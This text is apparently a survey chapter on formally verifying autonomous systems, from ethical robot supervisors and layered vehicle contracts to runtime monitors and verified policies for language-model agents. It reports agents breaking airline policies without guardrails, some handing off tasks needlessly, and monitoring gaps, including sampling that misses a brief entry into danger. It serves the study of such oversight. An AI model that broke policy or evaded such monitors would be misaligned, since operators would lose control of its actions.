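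Wrong predictions are more serious for this supervisor than for one that can only veto actions. When a false alarm triggers a veto, it usually causes only a delay. Here it could send the robot into the path of someone who was never in danger. The 2015 supervisor also simulated only one action ahead, so it could approve a harmless move that left only harmful ones afterwards.

### Whether the rules are good

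Bremner and colleagues chose Asimov's laws because they are simple and well known, and don't defend them as a workable code of ethics. They point out that the laws don't settle what to do when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one. In another of their experiments, the robot walked up to the dangerous object only because the person had told it to, as the second law requires.

The 2015 rules have their own problems. They add up the scores of everyone affected, so with the example scores, three collisions (12 in total) count as worse than one person falling into the hole (10). Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the rules also can't express that a robot is allowed to come slightly too close to a person to avoid its own destruction.

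In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that the common approach of writing the rules out explicitly and having the people affected approve them isn't enough. Their example is a smart home from their own work that decided against evacuation during a fire.

The house could turn on the lights and tell people to leave. Its rules followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a bad effect as the means to a good one. In a simplified version of the model, having the lights on was worth −1, because it uses electricity, and people's safety was worth +10. At night, people needed the lights to find their way out. Turning them on had a total value of +9, but the principle forbade it because the lights were a bad effect and also the means of escape.

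Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed this when reading the rules. The developers couldn't agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity as a separate side effect of the lights, one that nobody's escape depends on. The total would still be +9, so the verdict depends on how somebody chose to describe the causes.

They therefore recommend checking the rules against scenarios with a clear right answer, such as evacuating in any fire, by day or night. In earlier work on an uncrewed aircraft that had to make an emergency landing, the team ranked harm to people as worst, then harm to animals, then damage to the aircraft, then damage to property. A model checker tried every combination of four possible landing sites. It confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft would land on an empty road only if no empty field was available.

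Scenarios like these can expose a bad rule, but they don't help where people disagree about the answer. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes another method, the "ethical Turing test" of Anderson and colleagues. It compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's, so the result depends on which ethicist is asked.

### Permission to break a rule

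In their 2020 framework for certifying autonomous systems, Fisher and colleagues distinguish three layers:

| Layer | What it does | Example from aviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactions | Responds directly to the surroundings through feedback | Autopilot |
| Rules | Follows explicit regulations in normal situations | Rules of the air |
| Principles | Decides what to do in unforeseen situations, including whether to break a rule | Airmanship, a pilot's good judgement |

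The reactions layer corresponds to the control layer, and the principles layer acts as a manager over the rules layer. Suppose a drone is about to crash, and a geofence keeps it out of an unpopulated area. Fisher and colleagues argue that the drone should warn air traffic control and cross the geofence, because obeying the geofence would mean crashing where people live. Some machines don't need such a manager. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck or overheats can switch itself off.

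This power weakens any guarantee about the rules layer. Even if engineers have proved that the rules layer never crosses a geofence, the drone as a whole may do so once the principles layer can authorise it. They can still prove a conditional claim:

□ (breaks a rule → B every option that keeps the rules is worse)

The machine breaks a rule only if it believes that every lawful option is worse. The uncrewed aircraft had a similar guarantee. According to Dennis and colleagues, the earlier work proved that its agent never knowingly carries out an unethical plan if it has an ethical one, and otherwise picks the least unethical plan.

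A faulty sensor could still make the machine break a rule for no good reason without violating the formula. Engineers would therefore also want to prove that the machine never breaks certain rules, whatever it believes, and that it returns to the normal rules when the emergency is over.

To check the manager's ethical reasoning, certification bodies would need regulations more precise than those written for humans, which rely on common sense and professional judgement. Fisher and colleagues want regulators to specify which rules are absolute, which matter more than others, and what reasons justify breaking a rule. Regulators would also have to rank bad outcomes, for example by treating a crash into a parked car as worse than a crash into a pile of rubbish beside it. If the ethical reasoning is explicit in the software, a certifier can verify it against these rules and rankings. Otherwise,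 the certifier has to rely on test scenarios.

A certifier may also need to know why a machine broke a rule. A car that speeds because it has misread the limit has a different fault from one that speeds because it believes this will prevent an accident. Bremner and colleagues' robot has an "ethical black box" that could help, since it logs the robot's beliefs, the options it simulated and the reasons for its choice.

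Agreeing on the principles may be harder than checking them. Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time didn't allow drivers to exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening emergency. A car that sped to save a life might follow its own principles and still break the law.

### Rules that change with the situation

The 2015 supervisor rated a given outcome as equally bad in all circumstances. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) proposed giving each context a condition and a set of changes to the machine's values. In its smart-home example, being able to see is normally worth 10, but this drops to 0 when the condition "night" becomes true, because people are asleep.

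Two contexts can apply at once. If a "fire" context restored the value of seeing to 10, then during a fire at night the result would depend on which change the program made last. The design therefore requires any two contexts that can occur together to agree on every value they both set. The designer of this house would have to replace "night" with "night without a fire". The requirement removes contradictions, but the values can still be wrong, so the team also uses model checking to test whether key values are preserved in every context.

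Values that a machine learns from its users are harder to check in advance. Dennis and Fisher suggest storing them as explicit rules so that, whenever the rules change, the machine can recheck itself against standard scenarios and flag preferences that conflict with ordinary ethics.

*Formal Raising* (2026) describes related work by Ghosh and Smith, who label actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. They use model checking to analyse an uncrewed aircraft's behaviour as its surroundings change. Their method also covers settings with several agents. *Formal Raising* itself proposes checking ethical properties throughout an AI system's development.

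## A patrolling vehicle: contracts from route plan to motor torque

The proofs about the ethical supervisor relied on the robot's predictions and movements without verifying them, and the platoon proof represented each vehicle's controllers as a few delays. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures*, by Mazo, Compton, Cohen and Ames, tries to connect every layer of one wheeled vehicle, from the choice of the next region down to the torque on each wheel. Each layer has a contract, and a theorem combines the contracts.

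### The task and its three layers

The vehicle patrols a floor with regions called base, gather, recharge and danger. It must keep returning to base for ever. Between one visit to base and the next, it must visit both gather and recharge. It must never enter danger. In temporal logic, the task is

□◇ base ∧ □(base → ○(¬base U gather)) ∧ □(base → ○(¬base U recharge)) ∧ □ ¬danger

The new symbols are ○, "at the next step", and U, "until". The formula p U q means that q eventually holds and that p holds at every step before then. So whenever the vehicle is in base, it must stay out of base from the next step until it reaches gather, and likewise for recharge. The paper omits the formula's inner brackets, but its route fits only this reading. Avoiding danger is a safety property, and returning to base is a liveness property. The two middle parts combine the two, since they forbid an early return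 and require the vehicle to reach gather and recharge eventually.

Choosing torques that satisfy this formula directly would be hopelessly complex, so Mazo and colleagues divide the work:

- The top layer chooses the next region. Its model is a map, which lists the regions and the passages between them.
- The middle layer plans a path there, one position per time step. It treats the vehicle as a point whose velocity can change by a limited amount at each step.
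- The bottom layer sets the torques of the left and right motors. Its model is a set of differential equations for the vehicle's position, heading, speed and rate of turning.

The region chooser and the path planner belong to the agent layer, the torque controller is the control layer, and there is no manager. Because the map is finite, a program can solve the top layer's problem completely by searching the map and the formula together. The resulting route goes from base to recharge, gather, recharge, and back to base.

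### What a contract says exactly

Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, define contracts in terms of behaviours. A behaviour is one complete history of everything in the system. A component is the set of behaviours it can show, and a property is the set of behaviours that satisfy it. A contract is a pair of properties, an assumption A and a guarantee G. Three definitions build on this:

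- An **environment** of the contract is anything whose behaviours all lie in A.
- An **implementation** is a component that, when it runs with any environment of the contract, shows only behaviours in G.
- One contract **refines** another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Any implementation of the refined contract can then do the other's job.

Suppose the torque controller's contract assumes a dry floor and a gentle plan, and guarantees that the vehicle stays within 0.1 m of the plan. A contract that guarantees 0.05 m on both wet and dry floors refines the first.

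An implementation owes nothing when the assumption is false. Replacing G with "G or not A" therefore doesn't change which components qualify, and it puts the contract into a standard form. For two contracts in this form, the composite contract has

assumption: (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

guarantee: G₁ ∩ G₂

The symbol ∩ means "both", ∪ means "either" and ¬ means "not". The guarantee is that both components meet their own guarantees. The assumption is that the surroundings satisfy both components' assumptions, except in behaviours where one of the guarantees fails. Such behaviours can't occur while both components meet their guarantees, so the surroundings don't have to prevent them.

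This exception allows one component to supply what the other assumes. For example, suppose the planner's contract assumes nothing and guarantees that every plan is gentle, while the torque controller's contract assumes a gentle plan and a dry floor. A behaviour with a harsh plan breaks the planner's guarantee, so it falls under the exception. In every other behaviour the plan is gentle, so the surroundings need only provide the dry floor.

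The formula comes from three requirements. Any two implementations must together implement the composite contract. Each of them, combined with any environment of the composite, must also be an acceptable environment for the other. The composite is the strongest contract that meets all three.

### Translating between layers

The formula works only if both contracts describe the same kind of behaviour. The contracts for two motor controllers in one vehicle both describe torques over time, so an engineer can compare them directly. In the patrol vehicle, a behaviour is a continuous curve at the bottom layer, a list of positions at the middle layer, and a list of region names at the top layer. If the contracts came from different layers, the sets in the formula would have no elements in common.

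Mazo and colleagues therefore put translators between the layers. A **sampler** records the vehicle's position at regular intervals. A **quantizer** replaces each position with the name of its region. An event converter, which they call an **eventifier**, removes repeated names so that only the changes remain. Here is an example with one sample per second:

| Time (s) | Position (m) | Region | Event |
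| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.4 | base | base |
| 1 | 1.2 | base | |
| 2 | 2.1 | recharge | recharge |
| 3 | 3.0 | recharge | |
| 4 | 3.9 | recharge | |
| 5 | 4.7 | gather | gather |

The choice of translator affects what the task formula means. For the top layer, "the next step" is the next region the vehicle enters. The once-per-second list contains samples rather than these events, so its next step is one second later, when the vehicle is still in base and hasn't yet reached gather. Applying the same formula to that list would therefore produce a violation even though the vehicle has behaved correctly.

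Each downward translation produces a set of answers, since many curves pass through the same samples. Reversing the sampler gives every curve that stays within a distance δ of the straight lines joining the samples. Reversing the quantizer gives every position in the region. Reversing the eventifier gives every list with the same events in which the region changes at least once every N steps. This limit matters for liveness because without it, a plan that left the vehicle in base for a million steps would still be a correct translation of "go to recharge". In the example N is 30, so "eventually" on the map becomes a deadline for the planner.

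### Carrying a result downwards

The route satisfies the formula on the map. To conclude anything about the planner, an engineer must show that the map matches what the planner can do, and the match must hold in both directions.

A **simulation relation** pairs the states of the detailed model with those of the simple one, so that every step of the detailed model corresponds to some step of the simple one. The simple model therefore covers everything the detailed one can do. The same argument, without translators, was enough for the merged traffic light because nobody was choosing the light's next colour. But the vehicle's top layer gives orders, and it might order the vehicle through a passage that exists only on the map. An **alternating simulation relation** rules this out by requiring that the detailed model can carry out every order available on the map.

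To pair the states, Mazo and colleagues count the planner's point as "in base" only if the planner could keep it there for ever. Its position alone isn't enough, because a point 0.2 m from the edge and moving outwards at 2 m/s may leave no matter what the planner does. They put a passage between two regions on the map only if, from every such state in the first region, the planner can reach such a state in the second within 30 steps. Standard algorithms calculate in advance which states meet each condition.

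At the bottom, the real vehicle has to match the planner's moving point. The point changes velocity instantly, which a vehicle can't do, so the torque controller rounds each corner of the plan. The curve starts to bend half a time step before the corner and finishes half a step after it. In the model, a vehicle that starts on this curve follows it exactly, so the only error comes from the rounding. Along each axis it is at most

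δ = 3/32 × T × Δv

where T is the length of a time step and Δv is the largest change in velocity along that axis. (The main text also prints the fraction once as 3/16, but the calculation in the appendix gives 3/32.) With steps of 1 s and changes of up to 0.75 m/s, the error is about 0.07 m along each axis, or just under 0.1 m in total.

Each layer's contract assumes that the layer below behaves like its simplified model and that the signals from the layer above have a stated property. It guarantees a simplified model to the layer above and a property of the layer's own signals. According to the theorem, the composite of these contracts guarantees all the models and properties, and assumes only that the equations at the bottom describe the real vehicle.

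Translating a property down a layer and back up makes it less precise, and the theorem guarantees only the less precise version. If the planner's property is "the path avoids danger", the theorem guarantees that the vehicle stays within δ of a path that avoids danger. The vehicle could still be in danger unless the planner leaves a margin.

### A margin of 0.1 m, and an error of 0.3 m

Suppose the torque controller keeps the vehicle within 0.1 m of the plan. The planner must then keep the plan more than 0.1 m from the danger region. If the plan passes 0.15 m from the region's edge, the vehicle stays at least 0.05 m outside the region.

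The planner chooses only one position per second, so it must also keep the vehicle out of danger between positions. For a move from one region to the next, Mazo and colleagues require every planned position to lie inside the two regions combined, at least δ from their outer boundary. The regions are laid out so that the combined area is convex, as is the smaller area left after removing the margin. A straight line between two planned positions therefore stays inside the smaller area. The vehicle is never more than δ from that line, so it stays within the two regions, neither of which is dangerous.

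Now suppose the floor is wet, the wheels slip and the tracking error grows to 0.3 m. With the same plan, the vehicle can end up 0.15 m inside the danger region, even though every layer has satisfied its contract. The planner's path cleared the danger region by the required margin. The torque controller's contract guaranteed 0.1 m only on a dry floor, so the failure lies in the assumption about the environment.

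The top layer may not detect the violation. If the vehicle enters a dangerous region at 3.4 s and leaves at 3.7 s, the samples at 3 s and 4 s both show permitted regions, so a runtime monitor that read only the resulting list of events would miss the violation. To catch it, the monitor would have to measure the distance between the vehicle and the plan more than once per second.

A margin of more than 0.3 m would fix this, but it would also affect the layers above. A passage 0.5 m wide leaves the planner a 0.3 m strip when the margin is 0.1 m on each side, but nothing when the margin is 0.3 m. The passage then disappears from the map, and if it was the only way to gather, no route satisfies the task. Gentler driving would reduce the rounding error, since halving Δv halves δ, but it wouldn't remove an error caused by slipping. The paper's equations include no slip or other disturbance, so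 its δ is a lower limit for a real vehicle.

A fixed margin is also wasteful when the vehicle happens to be tracking well. Ames, Moeller and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms*, analyse a margin that varies with the current error. Let b measure the distance to danger and V the tracking error. The vehicle is safe from then on if it starts with

(λ − α) b − γV ≥ 0

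Here λ is the rate at which the tracking error decays, α limits how quickly the vehicle may approach danger, and γ measures how strongly a tracking error can push it toward danger. For example, with λ = 5, α = 1 and γ = 2, b must be at least 0.1 when the error V is 0.2, and at least 0.3 when V is 0.6.

The proof shows that the left-hand side, H, never falls faster than αH, so it falls more slowly as it gets smaller and never drops below zero. The result requires λ to be larger than α, so the controller must correct its errors faster than the vehicle may approach danger. If λ is only slightly larger, the vehicle needs a very large margin. The safety condition was already known, and the new paper derives it from a general theorem about combining layers. The derivation still assumes that errors only shrink, which would not hold during a sudden slip.

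### When each layer relies on the other

In the patrol vehicle's contracts, the planner relies on the torque controller to make the vehicle behave like a simple point, and the torque controller relies on the planner for a plan it can follow. Each assumes what the other guarantees, and the composition formula alone doesn't justify this circular reasoning. If the plan is too harsh to follow and the tracking is bad, both assumptions are false, so both contracts still hold. The formula would require the environment to rule this case out, which it can't do.

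The paper presents its theorem as a direct application of the formula, but a circular dependency like this needs a further argument. In the example, the planner limits the velocity changes in every plan it computes, however well the vehicle tracks the plan. This guarantee doesn't depend on any assumption, so it breaks the circularity.

Some circles can't be broken this way. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, give an example with two variables, c and d, that both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Take two pairs of contracts:

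| | Copying d into c | Copying c into d | Result when both run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | If d is always 0, c is always 0 | If c is always 0, d is always 0 | Both stay at 0, as promised |
| Liveness | If d is eventually 1, c is eventually 1 | If c is eventually 1, d is eventually 1 | Both stay at 0, and neither promise comes true |

Each process meets both of its contracts. The circular argument is valid for safety because any violation must have a first step. If c were the first variable to change from 0, the process that sets c would have copied a nonzero value from d, so d would have changed earlier, contradicting the assumption that c changed first.

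A liveness failure has no first moment. At any time, each variable might still become 1 later, so neither process has failed yet. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission". The aircraft that never took off failed in the same way, because its decision-maker and its autopilot were each waiting for the other.

Adding time to the contract solves this problem. Abadi and Lamport require each guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than its assumption. The proof is then by induction, starting from the fact that both guarantees hold at the start. If both have held up to step t, each component's assumption has also held up to step t, so both guarantees hold at step t + 1.

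Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, checked a rule of this kind with a theorem prover. He gives an example from the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for networks of safety-critical computers. The computers can synchronise their clocks only if they agree on which of them are working, and they can agree on that only if their clocks are synchronised. But synchronisation and agreement each depend on the other from the previous round, so the dependence leads back to the start, where the system must begin in a correct state.

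McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* applies the rule beyond safety, to liveness properties of an algorithm that lets processors execute instructions out of order. At the first step, a component has no earlier steps to make assumptions about, so it must meet its guarantee without help. The two copying processes can't do this, so they fail the rule's conditions. Rushby also notes that the rule is incomplete, meaning it can't verify every correct system.

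Continuous motion makes the induction harder because there is no next step. Two layers might start to fail at the same instant. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) finds that ordinary contracts are enough when one system feeds the next in series, but generally not in a feedback loop, which needs a stronger kind of contract. A planner that sends paths and receives the vehicle's position back is part of such a loop.

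*Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by making the layers alternate. The planner issues a target and holds it fixed for one interval. The lower layer moves towards the target, and the planner observes the result only when the interval ends. The induction can then proceed one interval at a time.

In this design, the lower layer alone is responsible for safety. It adjusts any target that would lead to a violation, so the system stays within its limits as long as disturbances stay below a stated bound. Liveness depends on both layers. The planner must not move the target too far at once, and the lower layer must settle close to the target before the planner issues the next one. If settling takes 0.4 s, the planner may issue a target every 0.5 s but not every 0.2 s.

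If the planner finds no acceptable plan, it repeats its last target. A patrol vehicle built this way would stay out of danger but might stop returning to base. This fallback is sensible, although a vehicle that stands still forever does not complete its task. Takayama and colleagues have so far tried the design on a simulated energy store that combines a battery with a supercapacitor.

They adjust the target rather than the motor command because a safety filter that changes motor commands also changes how well the machine tracks its plan, and the planner's contract depends on that tracking. The same reasoning applies to Simplex.

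### Properties that no single layer can settle

The patrol formula requires the vehicle to recharge regularly, but none of the three models includes a battery, so "recharge" is only the name of a region. If the battery ran out on the way to gather, the vehicle would never return to base, and the proof does not cover this case.

Adding a battery to one layer wouldn't be enough, because a limit on battery use depends on numbers from three different layers. Suppose the top layer never chooses a leg longer than 20 m between charging points, measured in a straight line. The planner's paths are at most 1.5 times the straight-line distance, and the motors use at most 2% of the battery per metre. A leg then uses at most 20 × 1.5 × 2% = 60% of the battery.

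The robot studied by Raïs and colleagues, which could move but not recharge, raises the same problem. The model of its executive layer, which starts and stops the robot's skills, is enough to show that the skill for moving can run, but not that it can't run infinitely often. Their weaker claim, about runs in which the battery eventually stays critical, holds because the executive layer checks the battery before each move. Once the battery stays critical, the check always fails, so only finitely many moves can start. The proof relies on this check, but whether the battery drains has to be shown in the layer that includes the battery.

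Raïs and colleagues see this as complementary to their other solution, which adds the battery's charge to the model. Weakening a property gives simpler counterexamples, but it can't replace modelling the numbers when the property depends on them, as with the 60% figure. They recommend combining the two solutions and adding only as much detail as the property requires.

### A contract for perception

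All these proofs also assume that the vehicle's knowledge of its surroundings is correct. In many vehicles that knowledge comes from a neural network, and nobody can derive a guarantee by reading the network's code. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) made an early proposal for giving such a network a contract.

Their example is a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. They split this requirement in two. First, the braking system must stop the car within three seconds whenever the network outputs "red", which ordinary model checking can establish. Second, the network must output "red" whenever the camera image shows a red light. Testing every image is impossible because there are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels.

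They therefore look for parts of the input space where the network is reliable. A program groups training images that are close together and have the same label. Each group gives a centre c and a radius r. A solver then tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every possible image within that radius, including those nobody has ever taken:

|x − c| < r → label(x) = label(c)

The network's contract consists of all the groups for which the proof succeeds. It guarantees nothing for images outside them, so a runtime monitor has to detect such images and trigger a fail-safe action. If a group fails the full check, the solver may still be able to rule out dangerous mistakes, such as confusing red with green, even if it can't rule out ones that may be tolerable, such as taking green for yellow.

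The team had tried this analysis on a network that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. They found 125 regions where the network always gave the right advice and 52 more where it never gave certain kinds of wrong advice. That network takes only five numbers as inputs, and the traffic light was only a hypothetical example. With camera images, the proven regions might cover so few of the images the car sees that the monitor would keep stopping the car. The proof also shows only that the network gives every image in a region the same label. The team hypothesizes that every image there really shows a red light, based on how closely the training images cluster.

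*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) presents a more recent contract that limits the size of perception's errors instead of listing trusted inputs. The paper's simulated warehouse robot must stay at least 0.40 m from a worker. Its perception system reports the worker's position to within a stated error, but only while the robot turns slowly enough for the camera image and the laser scan to line up. Perception's guarantee therefore depends on the steering, which in turn depends on perception.

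A language model writes the robot's steering program, so somebody has to tell it what the program must do. Damera and colleagues calculate this from the other contracts with an operation called the **quotient**. Let (A, G) be the contract for the whole robot and (A′, G′) the combined contract of the parts that already exist. The contract for the missing part has

assumption: A ∩ G′

guarantee: (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′)

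The steering program may assume everything the whole robot may assume, and also that the existing parts meet their guarantees. It must achieve the robot's goal, G, and keep the existing parts' assumptions, A′, true. The last clause only removes these obligations if the program's own assumption fails. An instruction that describes only the mission would leave out A′, which includes the limit on turning, so a program could satisfy it and still make perception unreliable.

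Testing the program by itself might not reveal the problem, because engineers usually replace the other parts with ideal stand-ins, and an ideal perception system works at any turning speed. The program can also fail if it treats the perception system's reports as exact. If the reported distance is 0.45 m and the error can be up to 0.10 m, the worker may be only 0.35 m away. By the time the program acts on the report, both the robot and the worker may have moved closer.

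When the whole robot fails in a test, Damera and colleagues blame a component only if its assumption held at every moment up to the failure. If the robot turned too fast and perception then misplaced the worker, the fault lies with the steering program. All of this requires a firm limit on perception's error while the robot turns slowly. Where no such limit exists, a contract can state a probability instead.

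## Customer-service agents: language models under a verified policy

The language model in the warehouse example wrote a steering program, which engineers could check before the robot moved. A customer-service agent has no such program to check, because a language model reads each customer message and decides on the spot whether to answer or to make a tool call, a request to run an outside function such as a cancellation or a refund. The model is the agent layer, and the manager layer is whatever software sits between the model and the tools. There is no control layer, since a cancellation takes effect in the airline's database as soon as the tool runs.

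An agent's tools may not stop it from making a mistake. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a test in which an agent deals with simulated customers. The airline's policy forbids many cancellations, but the cancellation tool carries out any well-formed request. In 78% of failures by the small model gpt-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

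### Why checking the code does not work here

AJPF could verify the platoon agent because programmers had written down every decision as a plan with a trigger and a guard. A language model's decisions come from billions of learned numbers. The code that runs the model does arithmetic on these numbers and is the same whether the model follows the refund policy or ignores it, so searching the code would not show how the model handles refunds. The model also has no list of beliefs that a formula could refer to.

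A language model also has too many possible inputs to check them all. AJPF tried combinations of true-or-false facts, and even those became too many for it to handle when the platoon agent grew. A customer can type anything, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰ possible messages of just ten tokens. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, adds that the model makes up its plan in response to what it observes, so nobody can check the plan in advance.

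A tool call is much easier to check than a conversation because it has a name and a few arguments of fixed types. The model also can't change a booking without making a tool call. Researchers therefore leave the model unverified, as in the Simplex architecture, and verify a plan that the model must write down before it acts, the policy that decides which calls to allow, or a small program (a gate) that allows or rejects each call.

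### An airline's rules as formulas

Soteria (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks both the plan and every call. Desai also led the work on SOTER, the drone framework.

Soteria uses two kinds of rule. A **tool contract** concerns a single call. A payment tool, for example, may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that it returns a confirmation number. A **policy specification** concerns the whole sequence of calls. The airline's rule that nobody may cancel a booking after flying part of it becomes

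∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.booking = c.booking ∧ c′.result = true

One rule allows a cancellation only if an earlier tool call confirmed that the customer has flown none of the flights in that booking. Another rule requires a refund amount to come from data that a booking lookup returned. Soteria checks this by tracking which tool results went into each value, so an amount that the model made up fails.

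A language model drafts the contracts and formulas from the company's policy and the tool descriptions. People then review the policy clause by clause to make sure there is a formula for every rule about changing data that can be checked from the log of tool calls. This took a few hours per subject area and produced 24 formulas for the airline and 33 for a retailer.

### Checking the plan before the first call

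When a customer asks to cancel a booking, the model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan is a flow chart whose steps are tool calls and whose branches depend on the results. He and colleagues give an example with a mistake in it:

1. Look up the booking.
2. Work out how many hours ago the customer made it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the booking. Otherwise, refuse.

Soteria translates the plan into input for Dafny, an automatic program verifier, and checks three things. First, every call must satisfy its tool's contract. Second, at least one option must apply at each branch, so that the plan never gets stuck. Here, "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover every case. Third, every path through the plan must satisfy every policy specification.

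For this last check, Dafny analyzes the log of calls that each path would produce. The path that ends in a cancellation contains no check for flown flights, so the formula above is false and Soteria rejects the plan before any tool runs. Soteria sends the model an error message that identifies the broken rule, and the model tries again, up to eight times. If no attempt passes in full, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and warns the model which rules remain unproven.

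The tools' results aren't known when Dafny checks the plan, so the proof covers every result that their contracts allow. This over-approximates the tools' behavior, and the proof holds as long as the real tools satisfy their contracts. The plan also must not contain loops.

Long plans are hard to write correctly, so Soteria has a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures, each with its own contract. For "cancel my booking and refund me", the model only has to connect the cancellation sub-plan to the refund sub-plan, and Dafny uses their contracts without examining their code. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

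### Blocking a call and finding another way

The model receives the verified plan as a list of remaining steps but chooses its own calls, so its behaviour may depart from what was verified. A monitor therefore checks each call before the tool runs. It adds the proposed call to the log of completed ones, evaluates the relevant formulas, and blocks the call if any of them would become false. If a rule depends on the call's result, the monitor can only evaluate it afterwards. The monitor also compares each result with the tool's contract. A mismatch means that the contract was wrong and the proof about the plan is unreliable, so Soteria aborts the run.

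Suppose the model tries to cancel without checking for flown flights. The monitor blocks the call and gives the reason, and the list shows the check as the next step. The model then checks and, if the customer hasn't flown yet, retries the cancellation, which succeeds. If the customer has flown, the plan leads to a refusal. A monitor without a plan could also have blocked the first attempt, but the model would have had to work out the remaining steps without help.

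Soteria has a stricter mode that permits only the calls in the plan. If a customer wants to cancel one booking and look up another, this mode might block the lookup because the plan for the cancellation doesn't include it. The normal mode allows the lookup because it breaks no rule.

The plan also helps with liveness rules, such as the rule for file-handling tasks that an agent must read back every file it writes. No single call breaks this rule, so a monitor that checks calls one at a time can't enforce it. Dafny can check that every path through the plan reads each file back after writing it, and the monitor checks for unmet obligations when the task ends.

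### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues used the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench, with a language model playing the customer, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a test of long procedures. They compared Soteria with four alternatives. One was the model alone, with the policy in its instructions. In NeMo Guardrails, a language model judges each call. AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check explicit rules as the agent runs, but have no verified plan. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule, in a single attempt per task:

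| Model | Airline: best alternative | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best alternative | Retail: Soteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 |

Soteria broke no rules with any model, while every alternative broke some. However, He and colleagues counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a score of zero is almost guaranteed. That score is good evidence that the monitor works as designed, but not that the formulas express the airline's policy.

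The completion rates are more informative, because τ²-bench has its own test of whether the agent did what the customer needed. Some of the improvement comes simply from having a plan. In 23 of the retail tasks, Opus 4.6 without a guardrail gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change. With Soteria, the plan specified which change to make.

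He and colleagues also added the parts of Soteria one at a time on the airline tasks. GPT-5.4-mini completed 44% of the tasks without a violation with an unverified plan, 46% when Dafny checked the plan, 50% after sub-plans were added, and 60% after the monitor was added too. For Gemini 3 Flash the figures were 32%, 32%, 38% and 62%. Adding the monitor helped most and verifying the plan helped least, though the team didn't test the monitor without a verified plan.

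Soteria's advantage over simpler monitors is less certain where the gap is smallest. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini, in which the model had three retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% on the airline tasks and AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The gaps for Opus 4.6 are much larger, but the team didn't repeat those runs.

Enforcing the rules can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On the Toolathlon tasks, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria. Most of the unguarded completions broke a rule, and excluding them lowers the unguarded rate to 11.6%. Soteria is also expensive in conversations because it makes a new plan at every turn. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents for the model alone.

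### A policy that remembers

Soteria's proofs are about plans, so people still have to read the formulas and judge whether together they rule out everything the company wants to rule out. This gets harder as rules and exceptions accumulate. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) verifies the manager's policy itself. It supervises agents that run commands on a computer, not customer-service agents, but its policy covers general actions such as reading, copying and uploading.

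In their example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but must not upload a confidential list of servers. The agent does three things:

1. It uploads the report. Tether allows this because the report is public.
2. It copies the server list over the report. Tether allows this too, but relabels the report as sensitive.
3. It uploads the report again, with exactly the same command as in step 1. Tether refuses.

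A policy without memory would have to treat both uploads alike, so Tether stores a label for every file, the highest label of anything the agent has read, and whether the agent has administrator rights. Fixed rules determine how each action changes this stored information, except that an action Tether blocks changes nothing. For instance, a copy of a file gets the original's label, so the label persists through any number of copies.

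To verify a policy, an engineer specifies a starting state and a bad state. The engineer then tries to prove that no sequence of actions the policy allows, however long, leads from the starting state to the bad state.

### A proof for one rule

A toy policy shows how such a proof works. Its only rule is: after reading a secret, send nothing outside. Three yes-or-no facts describe the state:

- **R:** the agent has read a secret.
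- **M:** the manager's memory contains a note that the agent has read a secret.
- **L:** the agent has sent something outside after reading a secret.

A state is bad if L is yes. The agent can read a secret, which sets R and M to yes, or read something public, which changes nothing. It can also send something outside, which sets L to yes if R is yes. The manager allows all reading but blocks all sending if M is yes. It has to rely on M because it has access only to its own memory.

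The proof needs an invariant. The obvious candidate is "L is no", but it isn't strong enough. Consider a state in which R is yes, while M and L are no. The candidate holds there, yet the manager would allow a message and L would become yes. That state never actually occurs, so the invariant has to exclude it:

**L is no, and M equals R.**

*Base case.* At the start, the agent has done nothing and all three facts are no. The invariant holds.

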